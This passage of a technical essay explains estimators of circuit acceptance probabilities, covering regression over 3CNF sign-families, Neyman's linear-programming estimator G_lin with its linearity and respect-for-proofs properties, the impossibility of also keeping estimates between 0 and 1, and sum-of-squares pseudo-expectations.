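This is an instance of the Hoeffding decomposition, which *Iterated Jackknives and Two-Sided Variance Inequalities* (2019) gives in general form. Any function of several independent quantities is the sum of its average, a term for each single quantity, a term for each pair, and so on, with all the terms uncorrelated. Here, each variable's set of signs is one independent quantity. Neyman's estimator keeps only the average and the single-variable terms. *Bootstrapping the error of Oja's algorithm* (2021) notes that this truncation is known as the Hájek projection. Including the terms for every group of variables would always give p(C) exactly, but there are 2^n groups.

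### How well it does on random formulas

Neyman tested the single-variable version on 10,000 randomly generated 3CNFs with ten variables and five clauses. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible inputs, so one can find the true acceptance probabilities by counting. The family average is (7/8)^5, or about 0.51, for every formula, so it explains none of the differences between them. The regression estimate explained 78% of the variance, so its typical error was a little under half that of the family average.

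That is a large improvement for such simple features. But five clauses have only fifteen places for ten variables, so a variable appears 1.5 times on average. This leaves little room for the kind of interaction that spoils the estimate for F, so the result is weak evidence about formulas with many more clauses than variables.

### Estimates below 0 and above 1

The method can produce estimates below 0 or above 1. Least squares penalises only the size of an error, so if p(C) = 0.1, it penalises estimates of −0.2 and 0.4 equally, even though a probability cannot be negative.

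Formulas for which this happens are easy to build. Suppose a 3CNF has 40 clauses and 60 variables, and each variable appears in two clauses with opposite signs, as x1 does in F. Each feature is then 48/49 of the family average, so each update is −m/49, and sixty updates bring the estimate to −11m/49, or about −0.001. The estimate can also exceed 1. Joining ten copies of the clause (x1 or x2 or x3) by AND leaves the acceptance probability at 7/8 but lowers the family average to (7/8)^10, or 0.263. Each of the three features is about 0.528, so the estimate is 3 × 0.528 − 2 × 0.263 = 1.06.

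In their 2024 paper on iterated expectations, Christiano and colleagues found the same problem with the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. The permanent is #P-hard to compute, but presuming independence in different ways gives three quick estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. Regression can combine the three so that the result is right on average over random matrices, but it gives the whole-matrix estimate a negative weight. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the row and column estimates are 0 and the whole-matrix estimate is positive, so the combined estimate is negative even though the matrix has no negative entries.

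For matrices without negative entries, they found it more natural to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-matrix estimate. The result can't be negative, but it is no longer right on average. The same method on the sign-family would multiply m by each ratio φ_i/m. The 60-variable formula then gets a positive estimate of about 0.0014, but the ten copies of one clause get 2.13, which is much worse than 1.06.

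Neyman points out that extra features can correct a bad estimate for a particular circuit, as φ12 does for F. But he proved that keeping every estimate between 0 and 1 conflicts with other desirable properties.

### Which family?

The estimate for the ten copies was wrong because the family lets each copy have its own signs, so the average doesn't account for the copies' signs matching. In a smaller family, where all ten copies must have the same signs, every member has an acceptance probability of 7/8, so the family average is exactly right.

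F has the same ambiguity. Its sign-family averages 49/64, but F also belongs to the family of formulas that share its signs for x1, which averages 48/64, and to the family that share its signs for x2, which averages 50/64. The family of all boolean functions of four bits averages 1/2. Each number is correct on average over its own family, so we can't choose between them by requiring correctness on average. A smaller family takes more of F's structure into account, but the smallest contains only F, and its average is F's exact output probability, which we were trying to avoid computing.

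Christiano and colleagues call the choice of distribution "seemingly arbitrary" and regard it as perhaps the greatest limitation of judging an estimator by its average error. They would like a method that does not depend on a distribution. Their objection seems right to me for circuits in general, but not for 3CNFs, where varying the signs is at least a natural choice. A circuit such as SHA-256 has no equally obvious family.

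### When the covariances are hard to compute

For the sign-family, a few lines of algebra gave all the averages and covariances that regression needs. With other features, even these can be intractable to compute, as Christiano and colleagues proved for a problem about Gaussian variables.

They take n jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0 and ask for the average of their product. By a theorem of Isserlis from 1918, one can find it by listing every way of dividing the variables into pairs, multiplying the covariances of the pairs in each case, and adding up the results. For four variables there are three pairings:

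E[Z1·Z2·Z3·Z4] = σ12·σ34 + σ13·σ24 + σ14·σ23.

The number of pairings grows exponentially with n, so a natural feature sums only some of them. A short description can cover exponentially many pairings and still allow a quick calculation, for example by splitting the variables into groups of four and multiplying the groups' sums.

The family here consists of the problems produced by drawing each σ independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Over this family, the covariance of two features is the number of pairings they share, which is #P-hard to count. Given any 3CNF, one can construct a feature whose pairings represent the possible inputs, and another whose pairings represent the ways of satisfying every clause. The pairings they share correspond to the inputs the formula accepts. So finding the best weights for just two features can be as hard as computing an acceptance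 probability exactly.

One can sometimes approximate the weights by sampling pairings from one feature, checking what fraction of them the other includes, and running the regression with the estimated covariances. Christiano and colleagues proved that this takes polynomial time if the features are sufficiently different from one another. It can take exponential time if two features share all but one of an exponentially large number of pairings. The hardness theorem covers only weighted sums, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method of any kind can combine two such features and be exactly right on average in the required sense.

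### No default to fall back on

Neyman treats a deductive argument in this setting as a family and a set of features, plus proofs of the averages and covariances used in the regression. Given such proofs, his more general algorithm, G_lin, reproduces the estimate for 3CNFs. Without proofs, one might hope to estimate the missing averages and covariances deductively too. Each feature is the output of a calculation, so one could write it as an arithmetic circuit and apply regression again.

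This requires someone to choose a family again, this time for φ_i. It may also make the problem harder at each step, because if the features are nearly as complex as C, the covariance between two of them is more complicated than p(C). The process must eventually stop at a quantity for which nobody has supplied features or a family with a known average, and the regression formula gives no estimate of that quantity. Gate-by-gate propagation always gives an estimate, because it can set an unknown covariance to 0. Neyman lists finding a reasonable default for regression among the priorities for future work, since it could make the method a much more general estimator.

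## Turning proofs into estimates with linear constraints

Neyman's G_lin accepts proofs of any linear inequalities between acceptance probabilities. It then uses linear programming, the standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find estimates that satisfy all of them at once. G_lin can also reproduce the regression estimate.

Christiano and colleagues describe a simpler estimator, which handles each quantity separately, as a deliberately bad example. Its arguments are proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and its estimate is the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Suppose X and Y are bits with such complicated definitions that nobody can prove anything about XY, X(1 − Y), (1 − X)Y and (1 − X)(1 − Y) except that each is 0 or 1. The estimator then assigns 1/2 to each product, so its estimates add up to 2. The estimates should add up to 1, because exactly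 one of the products equals 1. They are therefore inconsistent with one another, even though each is compatible with the proofs about its own quantity.

### Linearity and respect for proofs

Neyman therefore asks for two properties. An estimator G satisfies linearity if, for every circuit C, every free variable x_i and every set of arguments Π,

G(C | Π) = ½·[G(C[x_i = 0] | Π) + G(C[x_i = 1] | Π)].

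The true acceptance probabilities always satisfy this equation. Applying it to one variable after another shows that the estimate for C must be the average of 2^n estimates, one for each input:

G(C | Π) = (1/2^n)·Σ G(C[x] | Π).

Here x fixes every input bit, so p(C[x]) is C's output on x. The estimate G(C[x] | Π) may differ from that output if Π does not contain the computation.

Gate-by-gate propagation of means violates linearity even on the running example F = (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x4). The gate rules give 1 for F[x2 = 1] and 9/16 for F[x2 = 0], which average to 50/64, but they give 49/64 for F itself. The linearity property that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022 allows this because it applies only to expressions written as sums, and F is not written as the average of its two restrictions. Someone would have to supply a proof that the two are equal, which Neyman's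 version of linearity does not require.

Respect for proofs concerns everything else that someone might prove. An estimator has this property if a polynomial-time algorithm can take any circuits C1, …, Ck and any proof that

a1·p(C1) + … + ak·p(Ck) ≤ b,

where a1, …, ak and b are rational constants, and turn the proof into an argument π such that

a1·G(C1 | Π) + … + ak·G(Ck | Π) ≤ b for every Π that contains π.

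The property applies to every Π that contains the relevant proof, so once Π contains a proof that p(C) ≤ 1/2, no further argument can raise the estimate above 1/2. If Π also contains a proof that p(C) ≥ 1/2, the estimate must stay at 1/2. Two inequalities can likewise express p(C1) = p(C2), and proofs of both force the two estimates to be equal. Without such proofs, an estimator may give different estimates for two circuits that compute the same function. Christiano and colleagues point out that the strength of the property depends on the proof system, and they want an estimator that respects as many proofs as possible.

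### Why only some proofs bind

Not every proof about acceptance probabilities should restrict the estimates in this way. Suppose someone proves that p(C) is either below 1/3 or above 2/3, but nobody knows which. An estimate of 1/2 is then reasonable even though it can't be the true value, as it was for the circuit that scrambles a fixed string.

Linear inequalities are different because averaging preserves them. If a reasoner considers many possible values for p(C1), …, p(Ck), all of which satisfy some linear inequality, then any weighted average of those values also satisfies it. Estimates that behave like expected values should therefore satisfy every proved linear inequality.

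The same reasoning covers all convex constraints, which are those where every point on the line between two permitted points is also permitted, such as p(C1)² ≤ p(C2). Neyman says that G_lin can handle these if each comes with fast procedures for evaluating the function involved and its slope, and with proofs that the function is convex and the procedures are correct. In general, though, the algorithm can only satisfy them to within a small error.

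This restriction excludes proofs of independence, which mattered a great deal for gate-by-gate estimates. If C1 and C2 are independent, then p(C1 and C2) = p(C1)·p(C2), which is not a convex constraint. Suppose we know that C1 and C2 either both always output 0 or both always output 1. The product rule holds in both cases, but if we can't tell which case is real, we should estimate 1/2 for all three probabilities, which violates the rule because 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A proof of independence becomes usable if p(C1) or p(C2) is known. For example, if p(C1) = 1/4, the rule reduces to p(C1 and C2) = p(C2)/4, which is linear.

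### The algorithm

G_lin treats every circuit as a base circuit B together with a partial assignment A, which may be empty. For instance, F and F[x2 = 1] have the same base circuit. Let μ(A) be the fraction of inputs that agree with A, which is 1/2 if A fixes one bit and 1/4 if it fixes two. For another partial assignment A′, μ(A ∪ A′) is the fraction of inputs that agree with both, which is 0 if A and A′ fix the same bit to opposite values.

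Given a set Π and a circuit C = B[A], the algorithm has four steps:

1. Check each argument in Π. If it is a valid proof of a linear inequality between acceptance probabilities, add the inequality to a list. Ignore all other arguments.
2. For each base circuit on the list, add the equations that its restrictions must satisfy whatever function it computes.
3. Find a number p̂ for each circuit on the list so that the numbers satisfy every inequality and equation.
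4. Use these numbers to fit a simple model of B's output on each input, and return the model's average over the inputs that agree with A.

For step 2, let A1, …, Am be the partial assignments with which a base circuit B appears on the list, and let M be the m × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is μ(Ai ∪ Aj). Every vector v with Mv = 0 gives an equation:

Σ v_i·μ(Ai)·p̂(B[Ai]) = 0.

If the list mentions F, F[x2 = 0] and F[x2 = 1], then M is

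| | none | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x2 = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x2 = 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The vector (1, −1, −1) makes every row add up to 0, and the resulting equation is p̂(F) − ½·p̂(F[x2 = 0]) − ½·p̂(F[x2 = 1]) = 0, which is just linearity. The same method finds less obvious equations. If the list mentions all four ways of fixing either x1 or x2 but never mentions F itself, it gives

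p̂(F[x1 = 0]) + p̂(F[x1 = 1]) = p̂(F[x2 = 0]) + p̂(F[x2 = 1]),

because both sides are twice the acceptance probability of F. The true values are 3/4 + 3/4 on the left and 1/2 + 1 on the right.

In step 4, the model gives each partial assignment Aj a weight βj. Its estimate for a single input is the sum of the weights of all the assignments that agree with that input. The weights have to reproduce the numbers from step 3, which gives one equation for each Ai:

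Σ_j μ(Ai ∪ Aj)·βj = μ(Ai)·p̂(B[Ai]).

The algorithm then returns

G_lin(B[A] | Π) = Σ_j [μ(A ∪ Aj)/μ(A)]·βj.

The fraction in brackets is the proportion of the inputs agreeing with A that also agree with Aj, so this sum is the model's average over the inputs that agree with A.

### Proofs about F

Suppose Π contains proofs that p(F) = 3/4 and that p(F[x2 = 1]) = 1. Each equality is equivalent to two inequalities, so step 1 adds four to the list. Step 2 adds nothing, because no equation relates these two probabilities for every possible circuit. Step 3 has only one solution, because the proofs fix both probabilities.

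Let β1 be the weight of the empty assignment, which agrees with every input, and β2 the weight of x2 = 1. The equations are

β1 + ½·β2 = 3/4,

½·β1 + ½·β2 = 1/2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives ½·β1 = 1/4, so β1 = 1/2 and hence β2 = 1/2.

An input with x2 = 1 agrees with both assignments, so its estimate is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. This is correct for all eight such inputs. An input with x2 = 0 agrees only with the empty assignment, so its estimate is 1/2. For example, both 1001 and 1010 get 1/2, though F accepts 1001 and rejects 1010. Averaging over the eight inputs with x2 = 0 gives G_lin(F[x2 = 0] | Π) = 1/2, the correct value.

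That value follows from the two proofs, since the average of p(F[x2 = 0]) and 1 must be 3/4. G_lin also makes estimates that do not follow from the proofs. For F[x3 = 1], half the inputs have x2 = 1, so the estimate is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The true value is 7/8. x3 does not appear in either proof, and G_lin treats it as if it made no difference.

Adding the result of a single computation changes the estimates sensibly. Suppose someone runs F on 1001 and supplies a proof that the output is 1. The new weights are 3/7 for the empty assignment and 4/7 each for x2 = 1 and for the input 1001. The estimate for 1001 rises from 1/2 to 1, while the estimates for the other seven inputs with x2 = 0 fall to 3/7. That is the correct average for those seven, because F accepts four of the eight inputs with x2 = 0, and 1001 is one of the four.

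A different third proof can lead to an estimate above 1. Suppose it shows instead that p(F[x3 = 1]) = 7/8. The weights are then 3/8 for the empty assignment, 1/2 for x2 = 1 and 1/4 for x3 = 1. An input with x2 = x3 = 1 agrees with all three assignments, so its estimate is the sum of their weights, 9/8. All the proofs are correct and the model reproduces all three probabilities, but it adds the effects of x2 and x3 even where x2 = 1 already guarantees acceptance.

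### Why the algorithm works

Neyman proved that G_lin runs in time polynomial in the length of its input and satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs. Checking the proofs takes time proportional to their length. M has one row for each partial assignment on the list, so its size depends on Π rather than on the 2^n possible inputs. Ordinary linear algebra is enough to find the equations in step 2 and the weights in step 4.

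For step 3, Neyman uses the ellipsoid method, although any linear-programming algorithm with a polynomial worst-case running time would also work. The method encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and checks its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, every solution must lie in one half of the ellipsoid, so the method encloses that half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats the check.

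This only succeeds if the constraints have a solution, and the true acceptance probabilities are one. They satisfy the inequalities from step 1 because the proofs are valid. To show that they also satisfy the equations from step 2, we can build a table with a row for each of the 2^n inputs of B and a column for each assignment Aj, where an entry is 1 if the input agrees with the assignment and 0 otherwise. We then use least squares to fit B's outputs with a weighted sum of the columns. The errors of a least-squares fit are orthogonal to every column, so they add up to 0 over the inputs that agree with any given Ai. The fit therefore has the same average as B over those inputs, and its weights solve the equations of step 4 when p̂ takes the true values. For any v with Mv = 0, multiplying those equations by the entries of v and adding them up makes the left side vanish, leaving the equation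 from step 2.

The table is exponentially large, but it is needed only for this proof. The table also shows that G_lin is a form of regression over the inputs of one circuit, whereas the earlier estimator used regression over the members of a family.

Step 2 also ensures that the equations for the weights have a solution for any p̂ that step 3 produces. If there are several solutions, Neyman takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. The choice doesn't affect any estimate, because the differences between solutions cancel on every input.

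Respect for proofs now follows. If a circuit is on the list, the corresponding equation in step 4 makes G_lin's estimate for it equal to p̂. The first three steps don't use C, so the estimates for all the listed circuits come from the same solution and together satisfy every proved inequality. Further arguments can only add constraints. The argument π can be the proof itself, so no translation is necessary.

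Linearity holds because C, C[x_i = 0] and C[x_i = 1] have the same base circuit and therefore the same weights. G_lin estimates C by averaging the model over a set of inputs, and estimates each restriction by averaging the model over one half of that set.

### Recovering the regression estimate

The regression estimate for a 3CNF came from varying the signs of its literals. G_lin can reproduce it if we turn the signs into inputs. Let B be a circuit that reads n variables and a sign bit for each of the 3k literals, and outputs the value of the formula with those signs. For the family containing F, B reads four variables and six sign bits. Fixing the sign bits to 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 gives F. The average m over the family is the acceptance probability of B.

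Let Ai fix the sign bits of x_i to their values in the formula we want to estimate. By definition, p(B[Ai]) is the feature φ_i. Suppose Π contains proofs of m and of all the φ_i, and that every variable appears in the formula. Different variables have different sign bits, so μ(Ai ∪ Aj) = μ(Ai)·μ(Aj). With β0 as the weight of the empty assignment, the equations are

β0 + Σ_j μ(Aj)·βj = m,

β0 + βi + Σ_{j≠i} μ(Aj)·βj = φ_i for each i.

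Subtracting the equation for m from the equation for φ_i gives (1 − μ(Ai))·βi = φ_i − m. Fixing all the signs agrees with every Ai, so the estimate for the formula is the sum of all the weights:

β0 + Σ βi = m + Σ (1 − μ(Ai))·βi = m + Σ (φ_i − m).

This is the regression estimate. For F, x1 and x2 each have two sign bits, so μ(A1) = μ(A2) = 1/4. Their weights are −1/48 and 1/48, the weights for x3 and x4 are 0, and β0 is 49/64. The estimate is therefore 49/64, as before.

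Linearity forces the estimates for all 64 formulas, given the same Π, to average 49/64. Correctness on average had the same role for the family.

### What the two properties leave open

One short proof can establish a fact about every circuit, but respect for proofs only turns it into separate arguments about particular circuits. Suppose Π contains the two original proofs about F and a proof that p(F) + p(not F) = 1. G_lin then correctly estimates 1/4 for the circuit "not F". But it also estimates 1/4 for "not F" with x2 = 1, where the correct value is 0 because F always accepts when x2 = 1. The probabilities of F and "not F" add up to 1 under every restriction for the same reason, but G_lin needs a separate proof for each one.

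The estimate of 9/8 arose in the same way, because Π contained no proof that the acceptance probability of F[x2 = 1, x3 = 1] is at most 1. If we add that proof and a similar one for F[x2 = 1, x3 = 0], both estimates become 1, because they have to average 1 and neither can be higher. The estimates for the two restrictions with x2 = 0 then become 3/4 and 1/4, which are also correct.

Four restrictions are manageable, but a circuit with n input bits has 2^n possible inputs. A set Π containing a proof about each one would be exponentially long, and G_lin is fast only relative to the length of Π. Keeping every estimate between 0 and 1 is therefore an additional requirement, called 0-1 boundedness, which G_lin does not meet.

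Inequalities cause another problem, since they usually leave many solutions and step 3 accepts any of them. With the two original proofs, the estimate for F[x3 = 1] was 3/4. Suppose someone adds a valid proof that p(F[x3 = 1]) ≤ 1. The bound is trivial, but it introduces F[x3 = 1] as a new unknown whose only constraint is that it can't exceed 1. The solver may return 0 or even −5. If it returns 0, the estimate for F[x3 = 0] has to be 3/2, since the two must average 3/4.

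The regression estimate is just as fragile. The proofs of m and the φ_i lead G_lin to 49/64 for F only if Π contains no inequality that mentions F as a restriction of B. Adding a proof that F's acceptance probability is at most 1 makes this probability an unknown in step 3, and the calculation that produced 49/64 no longer determines it. Christiano and colleagues (2024) list this sensitivity to uninformative arguments among the algorithm's "many drawbacks". Choosing a solution less arbitrarily, such as by taking the centroid of the solution set, does not remove the sensitivity.

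G_lin also has no sensible default. If Π contains no proof about any restriction of a circuit's base circuit, the sum in step 4 has no terms and the estimate is 0. For example, F gets 3/4, but a gate-for-gate copy of F gets 0 until someone supplies a proof that their probabilities are equal, because G_lin treats the copy as a different base circuit. One could raise the default to 1/2 by subtracting 1/2 from every probability before fitting the weights and adding it back afterwards. G_lin would still have both properties, so neither property determines what the estimate should be without any arguments.

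For the same reason, G_lin can't use the reasoning that deductive estimation was supposed to formalise. For example, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/2 for a circuit that outputs the first bit of SHA-256. Step 1 discards this argument because it isn't a proof, so G_lin returns 0 if it has no other arguments. Christiano and colleagues find linearity and respect for proofs compelling, but they call the pair "insufficiently stringent" because an estimator can satisfy both without resembling any reasonable way of forming expectations.

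## Why efficient estimates cannot all stay between 0 and 1

A single AND gate is enough to push G_lin, the linear-programming estimator, outside the range from 0 to 1. Let C be x1 AND x2, and let Π contain three correct proofs:

- p(C) = 1/4,
- p(C[x1 = 0]) = 0,
- p(C[x2 = 0]) = 0.

G_lin gives a weight of 3/4 to the empty assignment and −1/2 to each of the assignments x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. Its estimate is therefore 3/4 for the input 11, 1/4 for 01 and 10, and −1/4 for 00, where both negative weights apply. These estimates average 1/4 over all four inputs and 0 over each pair that the other two proofs cover, so they are consistent with everything in Π.

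Other estimates are also consistent with the three proofs. If t is the estimate for 00, the second proof makes the estimate for 01 equal to −t, the third does the same for 10, and the first then makes the estimate for 11 equal to 1 + t. G_lin returns the estimates with t = −1/4, which gives the smallest sum of squares. But t and −t are both at least 0 only if t = 0, so an estimator that must stay between 0 and 1 has to return 0, 0, 0 and 1, the exact truth table of AND.

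The truth table of one gate is easy to work out. The problem is that a short list of easy proofs can determine an exponentially long truth table in the same way.

### Counting by staying in range

An estimator satisfies 0-1 boundedness if 0 ≤ G(C | Π) ≤ 1 for every circuit C and every set of arguments Π. Neyman proved that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator satisfies all three of linearity, respect for proofs and 0-1 boundedness. His proof uses such an estimator to count the inputs that a 3CNF accepts, a problem with no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = PP.

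Let C be a 3CNF with n variables and k clauses, each with three different variables. As before, let B be the circuit that takes the signs of C's 3k literals as extra inputs. A literal is true if its variable equals its sign bit. Π contains 8k + 1 arguments:

- One comes from the proof that p(B) = (7/8)^k, the family average.
- Each clause supplies eight more, one for each setting of its three sign bits. Setting each of the clause's variables to the opposite of its sign bit makes the clause false, so B outputs 0 whatever its other inputs are. This proves that B has acceptance probability 0 once those six bits are fixed.

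If B rejects an input, some clause fails on it, so the input agrees with one of these 8k partial assignments. The estimate for B under that assignment is 0 because the estimator respects proofs. Linearity implies that this estimate is also the average of the estimates for all the inputs that agree with the assignment. None of those estimates can be negative, so they are all 0.

The estimates for all of B's inputs must average (7/8)^k, which is also the fraction of inputs that B accepts. The estimates for rejected inputs are 0, so the estimates for accepted inputs must average 1. None can exceed 1, so each equals 1.

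The estimate for every input is therefore B's actual output, and by linearity the estimate for C is exactly p(C). Multiplying p(C) by 2^n gives the number of inputs that C accepts. For the running example F = (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x4), 17 arguments are enough to force an estimate of 3/4, which gives 16 × 3/4 = 12 accepted inputs, matching the count found by hand. None of the 17 arguments depends on F's signs, so they would force the exact answer for all 64 formulas in the family.

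The same arguments distinguish the formulas in F's family only if estimates must stay between 0 and 1. G_lin, which lacks that constraint, gains almost nothing from them. Its estimate is 63/64 for an input on which both clauses hold, 7/64 if one clause fails and −49/64 if both fail. Both clauses of F hold on twelve inputs and one fails on the other four, so the estimates average 49/64, which is the family average. Every other formula in the family also gets 49/64, because the estimate falls by 7/8 for each failed clause, and each clause fails on 1/8 of the inputs whatever its signs are.

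The theorem also implies that we cannot strengthen respect for proofs by requiring a linear, efficient estimator to apply universal proofs to all circuits at once. It takes one line to prove that 0 ≤ p(C) ≤ 1 for every circuit C, and an estimator that applied this proof to all circuits would be 0-1 bounded.

The theorem, however, depends on the three properties holding exactly. An estimator that ignores Π and samples each circuit always stays in range. With high probability, it also satisfies linearity and any proved inequality whose coefficients are not too large, up to a small error. Sampling doesn't help with exact counting, because an error of even 1% of the 2^n inputs is enormous. Allowing small errors in the properties is also not a good way around the theorem, because an estimator can then satisfy them without reading any arguments.

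### Dropping boundedness

Neyman chooses to drop 0-1 boundedness. He doesn't consider it very important, and would rather keep the other two properties and look for further ones. This fits his view that an estimator only has to take account of the arguments in Π, since no argument in Π showed that C[x1 = 0, x2 = 0] has a non-negative acceptance probability. If Π also includes proofs that the probabilities for 00 and 01 are at least 0, G_lin returns the exact truth table of AND.

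An estimate below 0 or above 1 can still be informative. Each of G_lin's four estimates for the AND gate is off by 1/4, including the estimate of −1/4. Answering 1/2 for every input would keep the estimates between 0 and 1 but double every error. Replacing −1/4 with 0 improves that estimate but raises the average estimate over the four inputs from 1/4 to 5/16, which contradicts the first proof.

The objection is that −1/4 can't be anyone's degree of belief. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins et al., 2016) explains the probabilities of a reasoner with limited computing power as the odds at which the reasoner would bet. If a ticket pays $1 when C accepts 00, someone who uses G_lin's estimates as prices values it at −25 cents, and so would pay 25 cents to get rid of it. Whoever takes it profits whether or not C accepts 00, without needing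 to know anything about the circuit.

This is a serious defect in a number meant to guide decisions, but an estimator that violates either of the other properties fails the same test. Suppose an estimator assigns 0 to C[x1 = 0] but 1/2 to each of the inputs 00 and 01. A user who trades at these prices would pay 50 cents each for two tickets, one paying $1 if C accepts 00 and the other paying $1 if C accepts 01. The user would also give away two tickets that each pay the acceptance probability of C[x1 = 0] in dollars. Both pairs always pay the same total, so the user is certain to lose $1. Violating a proved inequality allows a similar trade. By the theorem, unless P = PP, every efficient estimator gives some estimates that guarantee a loss when used as prices. The betting argument shows that 0-1 boundedness is desirable, but not that it should be kept at the expense of another property.

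### Weakening linearity

Another option is to keep every estimate between 0 and 1 and apply linearity only where someone has supplied a proof of it. For any particular circuit, the equation behind linearity is a linear constraint, so respect for proofs would require the estimates to satisfy it once a proof is supplied.

Such an estimator is easy to build. It solves a linear program made up of the proved inequalities and the constraint that each probability lies between 0 and 1. It then returns the solution's value for any circuit that appears in those inequalities and 1/2 for any other. It runs in polynomial time, and its estimates are bounded and respect proofs. Neyman's squeeze argument doesn't apply to it, because someone would have to supply exponentially many instances of linearity.

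The drawback is that proofs about a circuit no longer affect the estimates for its restrictions. Given the three proofs about AND, this estimator returns 1/2 for all four inputs, so its estimate for 11 is no higher than its estimate for 00. The midpoint estimator of Christiano and colleagues had the same weakness.

Linearity and boundedness both hold for all circuits, but the estimator can build in only one of them and has to wait for proofs of the other. Neyman's choice of linearity seems better for this purpose, because linearity carries information from circuits someone has reasoned about to circuits nobody has mentioned, whereas boundedness alone only limits each estimate separately.

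### Respecting fewer proofs

The remaining option is to weaken respect for proofs. Giving it up entirely is pointless, because an estimator that always returns 1/2 is linear and bounded. Sum-of-squares optimisation, a method for problems about polynomials, offers a partial weakening. Its estimates behave like averages over a probability distribution even when no such distribution exists.

*Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) introduces the idea with a charlatan who claims to know a distribution over three numbers x, y and z, each equal to 1 or −1, that always add to 0. No such numbers exist, because three odd numbers have an odd sum. The charlatan offers to state the average of any polynomial in x, y and z of degree at most 2.

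One set of answers that works is 0 for each variable, 1 for each square and −1/2 for each of the products xy, xz and yz. The average of (x + y + z)² is then 3 − 6/2 = 0, as it should be, and no square of a linear expression has a negative average. But the answers become inconsistent for questions of degree 4. If x + y = −z, squaring both sides gives 2 + 2xy = 1, so 2xy + 1 and its square must always be 0. The square expands to 5 + 4xy, and the charlatan's answers give this an average of 5 − 4/2 = 3.

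The charlatan's answers form a pseudo-expectation of degree 2. A pseudo-expectation of degree d is a linear map from polynomials of degree at most d to numbers that meets three conditions. It gives 1 for the constant 1, a nonnegative number for the square of any polynomial of degree at most d/2, and 0 for any polynomial of degree at most d that has one of the problem's constraints as a factor. Barak and Steurer observe in *Sum-of-squares proofs and the quest toward optimal algorithms* (2014) that the first two conditions capture a surprising amount of what proofs normally use about expected values.

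A pseudo-expectation can't give a polynomial a negative estimate if there is a proof that writes the polynomial as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints, with every term of degree at most d. According to *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP* (2017), one can generally compute a pseudo-expectation for n variables in n^O(d) time, which is polynomial for any fixed d.

These estimates do not all stay between 0 and 1 on individual inputs either. If the charlatan also gives 0 as the average of xyz, its answers determine a unique assignment of "probabilities" to the eight possible triples. The six mixed triples get 3/16 each, while (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) get −1/16 each. Barak's *A different type of pseudo* (2015) points out that such assignments can include negative probabilities.

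Estimates of simple yes-or-no quantities do stay between 0 and 1, however. If a polynomial f of degree at most d/2 takes only the values 0 and 1, then f = f², so its estimate is at least 0. The same holds for 1 − f, so the estimate for f is at most 1. Picking out a single input of n bits takes a polynomial of degree n, so degree 2n is enough to make each input's probability non-negative. The pseudo-distribution is then an actual distribution, as Steurer notes in the slides *SUM-OF-SQUARES method and approximation algorithms I*, but the n^O(d) running time is exponential at that degree.

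### What a limited observer should believe

Barak sees these numbers as a model of what a reasoner with limited computing power should believe. In his example, someone hides a clique, a set of k vertices that are all joined to one another, in a large random graph. The graph usually determines whether vertex 17 belongs to the clique, but finding the clique may take too long. The reasoner might start with a probability of k/n, where n is the number of vertices in the graph, and raise it if vertex 17 has unusually many neighbours. If vertices 17 and 27 are not joined, the probability that both belong to the clique should be 0.

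*Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* asks for estimates that are linear, efficiently computable and correct on average over graphs generated in the assumed way. They should also respect some set of efficient rules of inference. Different rules give different estimates, so the estimates are relative to a class of observers. Neyman's goal is similar, but Barak looks for an estimate that would seem reasonable to all observers with roughly the same computing power, whereas Neyman's estimator only has to take into account the arguments in Π, which can come from anyone.

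Observers of this kind can have beliefs about things that don't exist. Barak and colleagues proved that a random graph with no hidden clique is very likely to have a pseudo-expectation that describes a clique of nearly √n vertices, although the largest real clique has only about 2 log n vertices. Barak compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes. The estimates fit together, but Barak and colleagues say they are not "even close" to the true conditional expectations.

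The theory of pseudo-expectations is well developed, and its estimates are linear, respect a useful class of proofs and come from no real distribution. This makes it harder to dismiss G_lin just because its model of a circuit contains negative numbers, but it does not show that G_lin's estimates are good. Pseudo-expectations keep simple quantities in range, while G_lin gave −1/4 for one input of an AND gate.

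Pseudo-expectations can also contradict proofs that Neyman's definition would require an estimator to accept once supplied. A 3XOR problem is a list of equations, each fixing whether the sum of three bits is odd or even. Gaussian elimination quickly proves that a large random list has no solution, yet Barak and colleagues describe a pseudo-expectation, due to Grigoriev, that treats such lists as solvable.

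G_lin could use a degree d without giving up any proofs. For every base circuit on its list, it could add the constraint that the acceptance probability lies between 0 and 1 under each partial assignment that fixes at most d bits. The true probabilities satisfy these constraints, so the linear program would still have a solution. There are roughly (2n)^d such assignments, which is polynomial for fixed d. With d = 2, this would give the exact truth table of AND. It would not contradict Neyman's theorem, because turning B into a particular 3CNF means fixing 3k sign bits, and the estimate for that restriction could still fall outside 0 to 1 when 3k > d.

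## How estimates should respond to further arguments

Linearity and respect for proofs put few limits on how an estimate may change when someone adds an argument to Π. For example, adding a trivial bound can change the estimates of G_lin, the linear-programming estimator. Neyman found that trivial facts can still change the estimates if the estimator returns the centroid of the feasible region (the average of all solutions) instead of an arbitrary solution.

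### Inequalities that are always true

Take three circuits C1, C2 and C3, and suppose we know only that their acceptance probabilities p1, p2 and p3 lie between 0 and 1. The feasible region is a cube, and its centroid gives each circuit 1/2. Now let C be the circuit C1 AND C2 AND C3, with acceptance probability q. Whatever the three circuits are, these inequalities hold:

- q ≥ 0.
- q is at most p1, p2 and p3, because C accepts only if all three circuits do.
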